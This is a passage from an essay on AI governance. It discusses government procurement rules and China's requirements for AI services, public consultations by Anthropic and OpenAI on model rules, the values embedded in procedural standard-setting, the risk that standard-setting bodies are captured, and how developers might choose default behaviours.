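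### Governments with their own standards

Governments also claim a say in how models behave. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

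The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Much of the policy relies on disclosure. A company can show where its model makes ideological judgements by providing documents such as its standing instructions, specifications and test results, and under the order, officials should avoid demanding the model's internal parameters where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the principles, the company pays to remove the model.

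The disclosure rules are the most defensible part, because they give a buyer something to check. The standard of neutrality is more doubtful, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and so takes a side in a dispute on which it requires models to be neutral. A government may reasonably decide what its own staff should use, and the order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public. But a developer that prefers to maintain one model may give all its customers the version that satisfies its largest buyer.

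China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". OpenAI, by contrast, uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of a subject its models must not evade. No single set of answers could satisfy both. Separate systems for each country would be decentralised in a sense, but within each country a single authority could still decide what assistants may tell people.

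### Asking the public

The companies have also tried consulting people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the population, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules with wide support and compared it with one trained on the company's own rules. Roughly half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's rules emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on them showed less social bias in tests and was about equally capable. In 2024 Anthropic used a principle from this exercise, about respecting disability rights, in training Claude 3.

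OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives but had informed some changes. In 2025 it asked over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to questions about values, and their rankings mostly agreed with those its own rules would produce. When OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* that September, it credited this process with "several other improvements", which its release notes don't list.

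These exercises show that members of the public can write rules that work in training and can suggest things a company has overlooked. They don't amount to public control, because the companies chose the questions and the participants and decided which results to adopt. Agreement with existing rules is also hard to interpret when people choose among answers that the company's models wrote, since their preferred answer may not have been an option.

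A sample of 1,000 is also too small to represent small groups. More than a third of random samples of 1,000 Canadians would include nobody from Nunavut. For a question about polar bears, the organisers would therefore have to invite Nunavut residents deliberately and decide how much weight to give their views.

### Values inside the procedure

Critics can object that an agreed procedure hides the dispute over values, because transparency, openness to revision and wide participation are also values, and not everyone shares them. Loi's test appeals only to people who want a self-correcting environment for inquiry. A religious community that regards its scripture as final may not want one, at least for the questions it cares about most.

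Loi concedes that his Liberal constitution makes substantive claims, for example about when testimony against one's own interests deserves extra credit. He answers that people can still challenge these claims within the procedure. This helps people who accept the procedure, because those who lose a dispute can try again, but it does less for people who reject it. The religious community might agree to revisable rules for an assistant that everyone shares, since agreeing wouldn't commit it to revising its own doctrine. But if the assistant teaches the community's children that scripture is one view among several, the community would rightly say that the procedure had favoured somebody else's idea of inquiry.

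The procedural view also relies on some commitment to truth, because correcting mistakes only makes sense if some answers are wrong. A town could follow an impeccable process, with open meetings and a right of appeal, and still vote that its polluted water was safe. Its residents would have good reason to want the vote reversed because the water was unsafe, even if the process had no faults. Procedural consensus is therefore best suited to questions that the facts don't settle, such as how cautious an assistant should be and where in an answer it should put the evidence.

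### Who captures it

Any body that sets standards becomes worth controlling. A government can appoint its members, a company can fund it, and organised campaigners can outvote everyone else at consultations that most people are too busy to attend. Keeping the standards open to revision makes capture easier in one respect, because whoever gains control can change them quickly.

Defenders can reply that somebody already controls the rules. If a few hundred employees can change what an assistant tells millions of people, a public body with published minutes might be an improvement, even if lobbyists sometimes got their way. Having several developers consult different panels and publish their decisions also limits the damage, because a captured panel will stand out when its assistant starts giving different answers from the rest. This works only if the panels are independent, since developers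 that sell to the same government, or train on one another's output, may all make the same change at once.

A procedure can also protect some rules more strongly than others. It could let a developer change how warmly an assistant speaks from one week to the next, but require notice, outside review and a delay before any change to how it treats evidence. Because the delay could prolong serious harm from an existing rule, the procedure would need an emergency exception, which lobbyists would try to exploit.

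### Choosing a default on the first day

Even a perfect procedure takes time, and the Flat Earth user wants an answer now. The assistant has to decide whether to include the astronomy before any panel has met. Its choice will probably persist, and may influence the people the panel later consults.

This doesn't defeat the procedural view, but it means developers need a substantive reason for the rule they start with. One sensible reason is that users can complain about too much astronomy but, as with the missing kidney warning, may never notice too little. If the consequences are otherwise similar, it is better to risk the mistake users can notice, which here means including the evidence and letting them turn it off.

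A developer could also keep the starting rule from becoming permanent by accident. It could set a date on which the rule lapses unless the panel renews it. Before that date, it could announce a trial and give a randomly chosen group of users the alternative. The panel could then hear from users of both versions. Some would still prefer the version they got first, but those preferences wouldn't all favour the same version.
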